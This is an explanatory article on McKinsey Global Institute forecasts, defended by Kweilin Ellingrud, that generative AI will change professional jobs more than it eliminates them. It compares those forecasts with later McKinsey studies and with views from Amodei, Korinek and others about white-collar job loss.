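# Kweilin Ellingrud on generative AI changing professional jobs more than eliminating them

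## What does Ellingrud say generative AI will do to professional jobs?

Kweilin Ellingrud, a management consultant at McKinsey & Company, expected in 2023 that generative AI would change how professionals such as lawyers and engineers work without eliminating many of their jobs. Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or other content on request. They were a major subject of a forecast of the American job market through 2030 that Ellingrud wrote with six co-authors. The group expected the heavy job losses to be among clerks, cashiers and other service workers. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's research arm, published the forecast in July 2023 with Ellingrud as first author. Ellingrud was then a senior partner at McKinsey and one of MGI's three directors. Ellingrud defended the forecast's view of professional jobs in public that year and co-wrote a successor study in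 September 2026.

MGI accepts no commissions from businesses or governments, and McKinsey's partners pay for all of its research. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a stake in how employers and workers regard the technology. Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Generative AI and the future of work in America* that, to get the full benefit, workers would need to see the tools "not as job destroyers but as work enhancers".

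That phrase depends on the difference between augmentation and displacement. Augmentation means AI takes over or speeds up some of a worker's tasks while the worker keeps the job. For example, generative AI can search case law for precedents and write first drafts of standard documents, which both take up much of a lawyer's time. A lawyer could spend the freed hours working out how to use those precedents in a new argument. But a firm might instead find that eight lawyers can handle the cases that used to need ten, and let two go. If law firms in general did this, it would be displacement, where automation reduces the number of workers employers need in an occupation. The outcome depends on how much legal work clients want once lawyers can do more in each hour, and on what firms do with the time they save.

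### The 2023 claim

In their summary, Ellingrud and colleagues expected generative AI to improve how people in business, law, creative fields and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) do their jobs. They did not expect it to wipe out "a significant number of jobs outright". They did not say how many jobs would count as "significant", and their claim also allows for professions growing more slowly than they otherwise would have.

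Education appears in the forecasts by category and in the example of teachers, though not in that sentence. Teachers could hand over grading tests and part of their lesson planning to generative AI and give more of their energy to students.

The forecasts are of labor demand, the number of workers employers need. They come from MGI's midpoint scenario, the average of a scenario in which employers automate early and one in which they automate late. The last column counts occupational transitions, the times workers may have to change occupations because demand in their old one has shrunk.

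| Category | Workers in 2022 | Change in labor demand, 2022–30 | Occupational transitions, 2022–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM professionals | 7.9 million | +23% | 30,000 |
| Creatives and arts management | 2.2 million | +11% | 27,000 |
| Business and legal professionals | 16.0 million | +7% | 676,000 |
| Education and workforce training | 9.9 million | +3% | 280,000 |
| Food services | 13.7 million | −2% | 1.2 million |
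| Customer service and sales | 14.7 million | −13% | 2.7 million |
| Office support | 20.1 million | −18% | 4.7 million |

Occupational transitions across the whole economy come to 11.8 million (rounded to 12 million). About ten million are in office support, customer service and sales, food services, and production work. Nearly one in four office support workers may need a new occupation. Food service is also among the biggest losers, but overall demand there falls by only 2 percent.

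Business and legal work fits the claim least well. The category grows by 7 percent, or more than a million jobs, but about 4 percent of its workers may have to leave their occupation. No other growing category has as many transitions. A growing category can contain shrinking occupations, such as paralegals, whose numbers Ellingrud and colleagues thought likely to decline. Their list of the ten occupations with the largest expected falls in demand is mostly clerks, cashiers and sales staff, but it also includes accountants and auditors, whom most people would call professionals. STEM looks far safer on these figures. Software developers are among the ten occupations with the largest expected gains, and the 30,000 transitions represent fewer than one in 200 STEM workers.

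Ellingrud and her co-authors wrote that their research did not lead them to forecast job losses from generative AI, but that they could not definitively rule them out, at least in the short term. They took total employment in 2030 from government projections that assume full employment, so their analysis could not have shown a general loss of jobs. They expected the fields most exposed to generative AI to keep adding jobs, though perhaps more slowly. They also acknowledged that some teams would shrink. For example, a studio could make an animated film with fewer artists if AI can draw intricate storyboards. In a footnote, they added that the effects could be larger if adoption was faster or the technology gained new abilities. About knowledge workers, they felt able to state "with certainty" only that generative AI was likely to change their mix of activities significantly. That claim is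 about tasks, and it would be true whether or not the jobs survived.

Confino (2023), in *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says*, correctly reported that Ellingrud and colleagues did not foresee mass unemployment, but the headline attributed to generative AI both 12 million job switches and the automation of 30 percent of the hours Americans work. Both figures include other causes. Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that employers could automate 21.5 percent of working hours by 2030 without generative AI and 29.5 percent with it. The 12 million job switches also reflect online shopping, remote work and the move away from fossil fuels, among other things.

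### Ellingrud's own commentary

In *Generative AI*, a 2023 episode of McKinsey's podcast, Ellingrud listed writers, creatives, lawyers and consultants among those who would have to work differently because AI would affect parts of their jobs. Ellingrud then said that for some people AI would mean "a more fundamental elimination of the job", while for others it would remake how they spend their time. Ellingrud did not say which people, or how many. The remark is compatible with the report, which does not promise that every professional will stay employed, but it is a plainer admission than anything in the written summary.

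The statement in the same episode that best matches the report's headline came from Saurabh Sanghvi, a McKinsey partner and the report's second author, who called the findings "much more a story of augmentation" than of job loss. Sanghvi gave the example of teachers, who could spend more time with students if AI relieved them of administrative work. Sanghvi also said that the automation MGI had forecast before generative AI arrived, such as robots and ordering kiosks in fast-food restaurants, accounted for more of the results than generative AI did. The forecast losses in service jobs are therefore only partly due to generative AI.

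Ellingrud worried most about low-wage workers. Asked for the most surprising finding, Ellingrud said that people earning less than $38,000 a year were 14 times more likely to need a new occupation than the highest-paid workers. Ellingrud had expected some imbalance, but far less. Ellingrud's statement slightly simplifies the report, in which the factor of 14 applies to the second-lowest fifth of earners, those making $30,800 to $38,200, and the factor for the lowest fifth is 10. The report's explanation is that replacing the cheapest labor with machines may not be worth the cost.

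In the podcast, Ellingrud still took comfort in the prospect of more jobs at higher average wages after what would be a "tumultuous and challenging transition period" for the country.

In *Will generative A.I. be good for U.S. workers?*, a commentary published in *Fortune* in August 2023, Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi applied the optimistic view to particular occupations. They wrote that lawyers would spend less time looking up cases, managers would hand off paperwork and concentrate on coaching, and drug researchers would be freed from lengthy preliminary screening of chemicals. They thought all of these occupations would probably gain jobs by 2030. The article does not discuss artists or teachers, so it adds no support for the creative and educational parts of the claim.

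Near the end, Chui and colleagues called their optimistic scenario "plausible—but far from guaranteed". The caveat applies to the broad promise of higher productivity and better jobs, which they said depends on employers and government helping workers retrain. They did not single out the forecast of growth in professional jobs as doubtful.

### The position in 2026

Three years later, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, gave larger estimates for the period to 2035. They estimated that automation could remove demand equal to about 36 million American jobs, while growth in AI-related business and the wider economy could create demand for more than 40 million. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, gave the second figure as about 41 million. About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of current employees, might have to change occupation.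 That number could range from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how much automation reduces their need for workers. Ramírez and colleagues described these figures as model outputs, not measurements of what has happened.

Gioino noted that the 11 million is close to the 2023 figure of 12 million. But the earlier figure covers eight years and the later one about ten, so the implied pace falls from roughly 1.5 million transitions a year to 1.1 million, even though the authors now expect much more automation. According to Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, they think AI could automate more than half of US working hours over the decade, whereas the 2023 midpoint for all automation was just under 30 percent by 2030.

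Estrada reported that the authors still think AI is more likely to help people in management and law do their jobs than to replace them, because the work depends on judgment, coordination and accountability. They also expect AI to bring new duties, such as checking its output and redesigning how work gets done. More than 70 percent of all workers could need some reinvention, by which Ramírez and colleagues mean that new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of a worker's time.

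Catlin (2026) still put office support first among the groups losing jobs by 2035, with automation able to take on 80 percent of its hours. Catlin wrote the commentary, *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, with Eric Kutcher and without Ellingrud. The two McKinsey partners suggested that administrative assistants could move up into project management, since tasks they already know, such as planning and scheduling, make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. Many employers, though, also ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. If the suggestion is sound, some of the new professional jobs would have to go to people displaced from office support.

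The newer forecasts are hard to compare with those from 2023 category by category, because they run to 2035 instead of 2030 and MGI replaced its own 17 categories with 22 that follow the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau separates legal occupations from business and financial ones and splits STEM among computing, engineering and science, so the old figures of +7 percent for business and legal professionals and +23 percent for STEM have no direct equivalents. Arts and education still have their own groups, but a forecast for 2035 would not test one for 2030.

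The broad direction is easier to compare. The 2023 forecast had management growing by 11 percent, and Ramírez and colleagues again name it as a main source of new jobs, together with healthcare and construction. STEM, which ranked behind only healthcare in 2023, is not on that list, although they expect the AI boom to raise demand for workers in what they call the "tech economy". The 2023 forecast also had transportation services growing by 9 percent, but in 2026 Ramírez and colleagues list transportation and logistics among the declining fields. If the forecast for a whole category can reverse in three years, the smaller gains in the 2023 table, such as education's 3 percent, deserve only modest confidence.

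Ramírez and colleagues use accountants to illustrate augmentation, although Ellingrud and colleagues had placed the occupation among the ten with the largest expected declines. In Ramírez and colleagues' account, electronic spreadsheets did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants survived because their judgment became more valuable. They add that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the profession to grow faster than average.

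In November 2026 another McKinsey unit, the Institute for Economic Mobility, built on the study and estimated the split between augmentation and displacement. Gioino (2026) reported the results in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*. Of the working hours that automation takes over, displacement accounts for 36 percent among Asian workers, 37 percent among White workers, 40 percent among Black workers and 41 percent among Latino workers. In the remaining hours the technology supports a person who still does the job. If automation takes over a little more than half of all hours and displaces somewhat under two-fifths of those, about a fifth of current hours disappear, which is consistent with the institute's own estimate of 21 percent. By these estimates augmentation is still more common than displacement, but displacement makes up a large share.

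Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told *Fortune* that displacement does not vary much between cognitive and physical work, so doing cognitive work does not in itself protect professionals. In the same research, the institute expects automation to replace tasks that are standardized, easy to check and harmless when they go wrong, such as answering a routine billing question, rather than tasks like adjusting a patient's medication. Professional jobs contain both kinds of task. By that test, a lawyer's form documents are exposed and novel arguments are fairly safe, so a legal worker who mostly prepares form documents has less reason to expect augmentation than the job's category would suggest.

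## How did the report conclude that these jobs would survive?

The 2023 forecast also began with tasks, estimating how many hours of work employers would automate in each occupation by 2030. It then added the forces expected to raise demand for workers, and took the total number of jobs from a government projection. The automation estimate makes professional jobs look more exposed to generative AI than almost any others, so the forecast that they will survive comes from the expected demand and the projected job total.

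### From tasks to hours

Ellingrud and colleagues used federal data, mainly from the O*NET occupational database, to divide about 850 occupations into about 2,100 activities. They matched each activity to one or more of 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, logical reasoning or fine motor control. If existing technology performs well enough on the capabilities an activity needs, the hours people spend on that activity count toward technical automation potential, the share of working hours that technology could handle in principle.

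Generative AI raised that share from 44 to 62 percent of American working hours, mostly because machines became better at understanding natural language. MGI had expected them to match a typical person's understanding no earlier than about 2028, but by 2023 it judged that they already did. According to McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, a companion study from June 2023, activities that need this capability take up a quarter of all working time. In that study's figures, as given in McKinsey's *Automatic for the people*, the potential for automating data processing rose from 73 to 90.5 percent and for dealing with stakeholders from 24 to 45 percent, while for unpredictable physical work it rose only from 45 to 46 percent.

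Employers do not automate everything they could. MGI therefore estimated automation adoption, the share of hours that employers would automate by a given date. It allowed for the time needed to turn a technology into a working product and for the cost of that product compared with wages. It also allowed for slow uptake, since customers may object, labor laws may limit automation, and companies may lack the right skills. The cost comparison favors automating professional work, because professionals' hours are expensive and Ellingrud and colleagues described generative AI as cheap and easy to install.

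After these allowances, adoption by 2030 came to 29.5 percent of hours, against 21.5 percent without generative AI. The 29.5 percent figure is the midpoint between a late scenario of 3.7 percent and an early scenario of 55.3 percent, and the calculation does not show that it is the most likely outcome. The early scenario uses more aggressive assumptions for every main input. Generative AI adds about 15 percentage points by 2030 in the early scenario and one point in the late scenario.

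At the midpoint, generative AI adds 16 percentage points to adoption in STEM and education, 15 in creative work and 14 in business and legal work. The average increase across the economy is 8 points, and no other category rises by more than 9. The increase is largest for lawyers and judges, at 22 points, followed by several groups at 18, including schoolteachers and computer engineers.

### What adds the jobs back

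MGI weighed these hours against seven forces that raise demand for labor: rising incomes, an aging population, investment in technology, infrastructure spending, education, the move of unpaid household work into the paid economy, and the shift away from fossil fuels. It estimated the jobs these forces would create using input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, so the estimate for a new power plant also includes work at its suppliers. It adjusted for remote work and online shopping, and assumed that new occupations would appear at about the same rate as in the past.

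The strength of the evidence varies by profession. For STEM, Ellingrud and colleagues cited large digital projects under way at banks, insurers and hospitals, the growing need for protection against data breaches, and the work of installing automation itself. For education, they cited early schooling and retraining. The case for business and legal work is much weaker. They noted that these jobs had grown during the pandemic and that employers need managers to coordinate operations. Neither point shows that clients will buy much more legal or financial work once AI makes it quicker to produce. The forecasts for each category are also net figures, so a reader cannot separate the jobs that automation removes from those that rising demand adds.

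### A total fixed in advance

MGI estimated the total number of jobs in 2030 by applying growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2021–31 projections to the 2022 workforce. Those projections assume full employment in the target year.

Full employment here does not mean that everyone has a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it as unemployment at the lowest rate that keeps inflation stable, with no extra unemployment from a recession. The Bureau makes the assumption so that booms and slumps do not obscure long-term trends, which is sensible in a guide for people choosing careers. One of its formulas for the economy's potential supply of labor shows what follows. Leaving out weekly hours, it amounts to

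potential employment = (1 − unemployment rate) × participation rate × adult population

where the participation rate is the share of adults who have or want a job. Technology does not appear in it. The Bureau accepts that a lasting shock, including one from technology, can raise the rate of unemployment that counts as normal. But that rate goes into the model as an assumption, so a wave of AI layoffs would appear in the projection only if the Bureau's economists had already put it there.

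According to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* of August 2026, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projections would show more output and exactly the same employment. Uneven effects could change the mix of jobs, but the Bureau has no data to estimate them, so it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if the pace is much faster.

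Ellingrud and colleagues forecast a net increase of about 6.7 million jobs by 2030, or 4 percent. That growth comes from the Bureau's projections, not from MGI's findings about AI. Business and legal work is forecast to grow 7 percent, only a little faster than the workforce as a whole, while education is forecast to grow more slowly, at 3 percent.

MGI estimated the mix of jobs, and its method could have shown professions shrinking, as it did for office support. But when the total number of jobs is fixed, jobs lost in one occupation must be added to others. Such a forecast is better at ranking occupations than at establishing whether any of them will grow.

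Ellingrud and colleagues stated the full-employment assumption in the main text. It was more natural in mid-2023 than it may sound, because unemployment was below 4 percent, about ten million positions were vacant, and they expected retirements to keep labor scarce.

### How much more work would professionals need?

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on demand. What follows is an illustration, not MGI's formula. Suppose automation takes over a share *a* of the hours behind each piece of work, and clients buy a fraction *g* more work than before. The number of workers needed then changes by

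(1 + *g*)(1 − *a*) − 1

With 30 percent of hours automated, 70 lawyers can do what used to take 100. To keep all its lawyers busy, a firm with 100 of them needs 43 percent more work, because 100 divided by 70 is 1.43. To grow to 107 lawyers, in line with the 7 percent forecast for business and legal jobs, it needs 53 percent more. Over eight years, those increases work out to 4.6 and 5.5 percent a year. The table repeats the calculation with MGI's late and early scenarios, which are averages for all work, not figures for law.

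| Share of hours automated | Extra output needed to keep headcount level | Extra output needed for 7% more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (late scenario) | 4% | 11% |
| 30% (midpoint) | 43% | 53% |
| 55% (early scenario) | 122% | 138% |

The calculation overstates job losses in one respect, because it assumes the firm stops paying for every automated hour. If lawyers spend part of the saved time checking the AI's drafts or preparing a case more thoroughly, the effective value of *a* is lower. Part of the growth would also happen anyway as the population and its income rise.

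Lower prices could supply some of the rest. If labor were a law firm's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by 30 percent, and clients could buy 43 percent more work for the same money. Jobs would therefore hold steady only if clients kept spending as much on lawyers as before, and grow only if they spent more. That is plausible where many people now go without a service because they cannot afford it, but much less plausible where something other than price sets the quantity. For example, a company that must have its accounts audited once a year will not order a second audit because the price has fallen. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, its clients have no new reason to buy more.

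Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a rival of McKinsey, treats this as a separate question in its model of American jobs. BCG (2026) considers how many tasks AI can automate, whether AI replaces or assists workers, and whether demand for their output can grow. BCG expects that automation is more likely to increase employment where demand can grow.

Civil engineering is the most persuasive example in the 2023 study. Ellingrud and her colleagues expected generative AI to account for building codes from the start of a design, reducing errors and rework in plumbing and electrical systems. Engineers could also compare more designs to find the one that uses the least energy or material. People want more housing and infrastructure than the country has, so cheaper design could well lead to more design work.

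Teachers could use the time they save to work with students, which would improve teaching without anyone having to buy more of it, though school budgets would still determine how many teachers there are. The case that lawyers' jobs would survive is weaker, though some people who now go without a lawyer might hire one if prices fell. The case is weakest for writers. The authors expected AI to produce first drafts and technical text while writers went on reporting, editing and applying judgment. They said the help with drafts could greatly raise productivity, but did not argue that readers would want correspondingly more to read.

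New tasks are another source of work. The study describes an imaginary software developer, Serena, who divides her time among 21 activities. By 2030, AI writes her first drafts of code, and she spends more time working with colleagues and takes on new duties such as setting data privacy rules. She keeps her job partly because her employer has grown and sells more products, so the example assumes the demand that a skeptic would question.

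### The productivity estimate

Ellingrud and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth through 2030. MGI converted the automated hours into an equivalent number of full-time workers and multiplied that number by output per worker in 2022. This counts as extra output only because MGI again assumed that people whose work is automated would go on to produce something else. For the lower estimate, MGI assumed they would return to work at 2022 levels of productivity, and for the upper estimate, at 2030 levels. MGI also made the cautious assumption that machines do the work no better than the people they replace.

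Suppose AI takes over 8 percent of the work in an economy of 100 workers. If the eight displaced workers find equally productive jobs, output rises by 8 percent, or about 1 percent a year over eight years, slightly above MGI's range. If they never work again, total output stays the same, but output per remaining worker rises by almost 9 percent because 92 people now produce what 100 did. A rise in productivity therefore does not by itself show that the jobs survived.

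The authors thought American productivity could grow by 3 to 4 percent a year with generative AI and all other kinds of automation combined, compared with 1.4 percent since 2005. Gurneet Singh Dandona, a co-author, told TechRepublic that such growth would be "quite extraordinary". The authors said it would depend on workers getting help to learn new skills.

### Automated work and lost jobs

MGI estimated technical automation potential again in November 2025, in a study by several of Ellingrud's colleagues but not Ellingrud. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American working hours, with software agents doing 44 percent and robots 13 percent. The study uses both terms broadly, "agents" for machines that do mental work and "robots" for machines that do physical work.

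The 57 percent is not comparable with the 62 percent from 2023 because it comes from the later and more cautious of two scenarios. The other scenario gives 65 percent, and the average of the two is 61 percent, almost the same as the 2023 midpoint. AI systems improved a great deal in those two years, so the lack of a clear rise suggests that the result depends heavily on how MGI's experts rate each capability.

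Yee and colleagues stressed that the 57 percent is not a forecast of job losses. They also grouped occupations by who could do most of the work. In one group, which includes secondary school teachers, people would do most of it with help from agents. In another, which includes lawyers, software developers and accountants, agents could do most of it, with people to guide and check them. This second group makes up 30 percent of the workforce. They left open whether new demand would absorb workers displaced by automation.

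In the 2026 study that Ellingrud co-wrote, Ramírez and colleagues argue that automated work does not turn into lost jobs one for one. They estimate that demand for labor would fall by 36 million jobs, or about 23 percent of current employment. Estrada reported that automation could absorb half of all working hours by 2035, so roughly speaking, a little under half of the automated work would reduce demand for labor. By the arithmetic above, keeping headcount level would take 30 percent more output after a 23 percent cut and twice the output after a 50 percent cut.

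Ramírez and colleagues expect an aging population, rising living standards, and investment in AI and infrastructure to replace the lost demand. They also count on AI creating jobs "that we cannot yet imagine". Earlier technologies did create such jobs, but nobody can check in advance whether AI will. They expect the United States to have more jobs in 2035 than today and fewer people to fill them, so they think a shortage of workers is more likely than a shortage of work.

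Their example of spreadsheets and accountants fits the arithmetic well. Calculation was only part of an accountant's job, so a moderate rise in demand for financial advice and analysis was enough to save the occupation. But spreadsheets displaced some clerks, because calculation was nearly their whole job. If a machine takes over 90 percent of the hours, output has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, and no plausible fall in price would raise demand that much.

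The example is less useful for predicting which side of that line today's accountants will fall on, because spreadsheets did sums and left judgment to people. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that AI now extends into reasoning, communication and judgment, and that employment may not recover as it did after earlier waves of automation. They offer radiology as a counterexample. Employment of American radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI became much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to help them.

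## Why do others expect more white-collar job loss?

The best-known forecast of heavy white-collar losses comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. His warning covered technology, finance, law and consulting, all fields in which Ellingrud and her colleagues expected more jobs by 2030. Amodei and Anton Korinek, an economist who has modeled such losses, dispute the claim Ellingrud makes but do not argue against her by name.

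### Amodei's forecast

Amodei has kept the figure of one half but changed the wording around it. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". A job can be disrupted without disappearing, although Fortune (2026) still described this as a prediction that jobs would be eliminated. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested in May 2026 that automation could multiply what each worker produces. It also reports that in June Amodei said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

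Anthropic sells software that does white-collar work, so warning about the software's power also promotes it. Amodei acknowledged in the 2025 interview that critics dismiss such warnings as hype. But he also proposed a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic money.

The predicted loss of half of entry-level posts could be consistent with the 2023 claim. If those posts make up a fifth of a profession, losing half of them removes a tenth of its jobs, and growth in senior posts could make up for that. The predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the 2023 forecast assumed full employment.

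### Korinek's scenarios

Before working with Anthropic, Korinek argued in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that the role of labor would diminish as AI advanced toward artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most mental work. By June 2026, Korinek listed affiliations with both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The Institute published the model, so the model comes from a company with the same commercial interest as Amodei.

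*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to the start of 2030. It presents them as scenarios rather than predictions and gives no probabilities. It classes management, professional, sales and office jobs as "cognitive" occupations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
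| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the extreme scenario barely reaches Amodei's range for unemployment, and it requires the economy to grow 15 percent a year. But the model leaves out recessions and advances in robotics, either of which could raise unemployment.

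The substantial scenario is much closer to MGI's 2023 forecast than its job losses suggest. AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work in this scenario and replaces the worker in three-quarters of those cases, automating about 9 percent of all work. At the midpoint of MGI's forecast, generative AI added 8 percentage points to the share of hours automated by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the scenario's economic growth is similar to 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, including one from MGI.

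Cognitive employment could fall 3.9 percent without professions shrinking, because the group includes clerks and sales staff, whom Ellingrud and colleagues also expected to lose jobs. Their 2023 forecasts for STEM, creative work, business and law, education, customer service and sales, and office support add up to a net loss of about 3 percent, even though four of those six categories grow. Including managers and health professionals, whom Korinek and colleagues also count as cognitive workers, would improve that total. The extreme scenario is harder to reconcile with Ellingrud's claim, because more than half of office and sales workers would have to lose their jobs for the other groups to lose none.

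### What agents leave for people to do

The 2023 forecast was based on what machines could do that year, and it said that new abilities could enlarge the effects. Since then, companies have built AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Zhao (赵), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, reported an estimate by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, that the range of tasks models can complete unaided doubles every four to seven months. If so, the work left to a lawyer or engineer could shrink well before 2030.

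People whose tasks disappear can usually take on new ones. In his January essay, Amodei disputes that this will continue, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". His reasoning, as Saanya Ojha summarizes it in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, is that the jobs that would normally emerge consist of the same kinds of mental work that AI does well. The extreme scenario reflects this assumption by setting new tasks at zero.

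MGI had assumed that new occupations would appear at about the same rate as in the past, but that rate has varied. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose estimates Korinek and colleagues use, estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but that about half as many tasks were created as were automated from then until 2017. The later period gives less support to the optimistic view, even before any effect of AI.

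McCrory replies that people remain necessary. No job in O*NET, the federal database MGI also used, has all its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also found that users with more expertise in a subject succeed more often and recover better when the AI fails. This is good evidence against the wholesale replacement of professionals, but weaker evidence about how many of them an employer needs, since a firm can cut staff even when AI does only part of each job.

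Many professionals held a view similar to Ellingrud's when the McKinsey forecast appeared. In workshops that Google researchers ran in July 2023, 54 people from seven fields, including law, journalism and software, mostly expected AI to do menial work under human review. Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*, also recorded a fear that AI would make their work less skilled. The participants knew their jobs well, but they were thinking about changes over the next year or two, and AI agents were not yet in common use.

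In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more recent argument for human judgment. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If the gap lasts, a lawyer planning strategy in a difficult case would be better protected than a programmer writing routine code, which a computer can test. That fits poorly with the 2023 forecast that STEM work would grow more than three times as fast as business and legal work.

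### Closing the way in

Amodei's forecast is about junior staff because they do much of the work that is easiest to hand over to AI. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, made the same argument in a newspaper article that Axios quoted in 2025. He warned that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" for workers such as junior software developers, junior paralegals and first-year lawyers, who used to learn by reviewing documents. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sells AI tools to employers.

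The 2023 method could easily miss this kind of loss. MGI forecast the number of workers in each occupation, not the number at each level of seniority. Its count of occupational transitions also omits graduates who never enter an occupation. For example, a firm of 100 lawyers might usually hire five graduates a year to replace five people who leave. If it hires five experienced lawyers instead, its headcount does not change and AI appears only to have augmented its staff, even though five graduates miss out on jobs there.

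Not every firm can do that for long, because someone has to train the lawyers who become experienced. As experienced lawyers became scarce, their pay would rise and employers would have a reason to take on beginners again. That could take years, too late for the graduates of the late 2020s. Hiring fewer beginners also complicates the argument that judgment will stay with people, since professionals have traditionally acquired judgment by doing the routine work that AI now takes over.

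Korinek and colleagues cannot test Amodei's figure for entry-level jobs because their model treats all cognitive workers as alike. They cite research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, which found that when a machine takes over the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, whereas automating the expert parts lowers both expertise and pay. The first case matches what Ellingrud and colleagues hoped for lawyers and engineers, but it does little to help people who are not yet experts.

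### Whether clients want more

In May 2026 Amodei argued that growing demand could keep people in work. "If you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%", he said, and each person becomes ten times as productive. The idea goes back to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they use it more efficiently. But for everyone to keep a job, clients would have to buy ten times as much.

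Korinek and colleagues put a number on this response. Once displaced workers have found jobs elsewhere, employment outside the cognitive occupations has risen by approximately

(1 − *n*) × *p* × *x* + (1 − *σ*) × (1 − *p*) × *x* × *b*

*x* is the share of the economy's work done with AI, *p* is the share of that work in which AI replaces the worker, and *n* is the number of new human tasks for each automated one. *b* is the productivity gain on a logarithmic scale, and *σ* measures how strongly buyers respond when a task becomes cheaper.

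In the substantial scenario, *x* is 0.12, *p* is 0.75, *n* is 0.25, *b* is 0.45 and *σ* is 0.5. Replacement then contributes 6.8 percent and augmentation 0.7 percent. There are about five cognitive workers for every three others, so a rise of about 7.4 percent in other jobs means a fall of about 4.5 percent in cognitive ones, close to the 3.9 percent in the full model. More than nine-tenths of the shift comes from tasks that AI does alone. Augmentation eliminates few jobs in this model, as Ellingrud and colleagues would expect, and job loss depends mainly on how much of the work AI does without a person.

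Augmentation still reduces the need for some labor. A gain of 0.45 cuts the cost of an assisted task by 36 percent. Buyers then take 25 percent more of it, but the hours people spend on the task still fall by 20 percent. Hours would hold steady if *σ*, which measures how strongly demand responds to cost, were 1, and would rise if it were higher. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of *σ* range from below 1 to above 1, so economists have not settled whether cheaper professional work means less employment or more.

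For tasks that AI performs alone, *σ* drops out of this approximation and new tasks matter instead. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, compared with about three-quarters of the use of Claude through other companies' software. If the latter becomes the norm, professional jobs will depend increasingly on new tasks that nobody can yet identify.

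### How fast employers move

Amodei expects companies to shift from using AI to assist workers to using it to replace them in "as little as a couple of years or less". In the 2025 interview, Axios wrote that chief executives were working furiously to find out when AI could displace staff, and predicted that the change would come gradually and then suddenly. Axios asked its own managers to explain, before filling a job, why AI could not do it. A company can stop hiring much faster than it can retrain its staff or find new clients, so rapid adoption could cut jobs before demand grows.

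MGI's 2023 forecast included an early scenario with fast adoption, but its published figures for each profession come from the midpoint of its range. Someone who agrees with Amodei about the pace of adoption can therefore accept much of MGI's method and still reject its headline conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues give the best case for a slower pace. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will hold back its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also regard bans on AI legal advice as an obstacle to progress. Such bans would protect lawyers from replacement but also keep prices up and leave some people without help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment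 Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense.

Evidence from inside companies fits this account. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that employers use AI for only a fraction of what it can do. McCrory told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that a model at a large firm often cannot reach the information it needs until the firm reorganizes its data. Zhao reported that McCrory expects a costly period of experiment before the gains arrive. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from a similar position in mid-2026, with AI affecting about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people using it in about a tenth of the cases where it could help.

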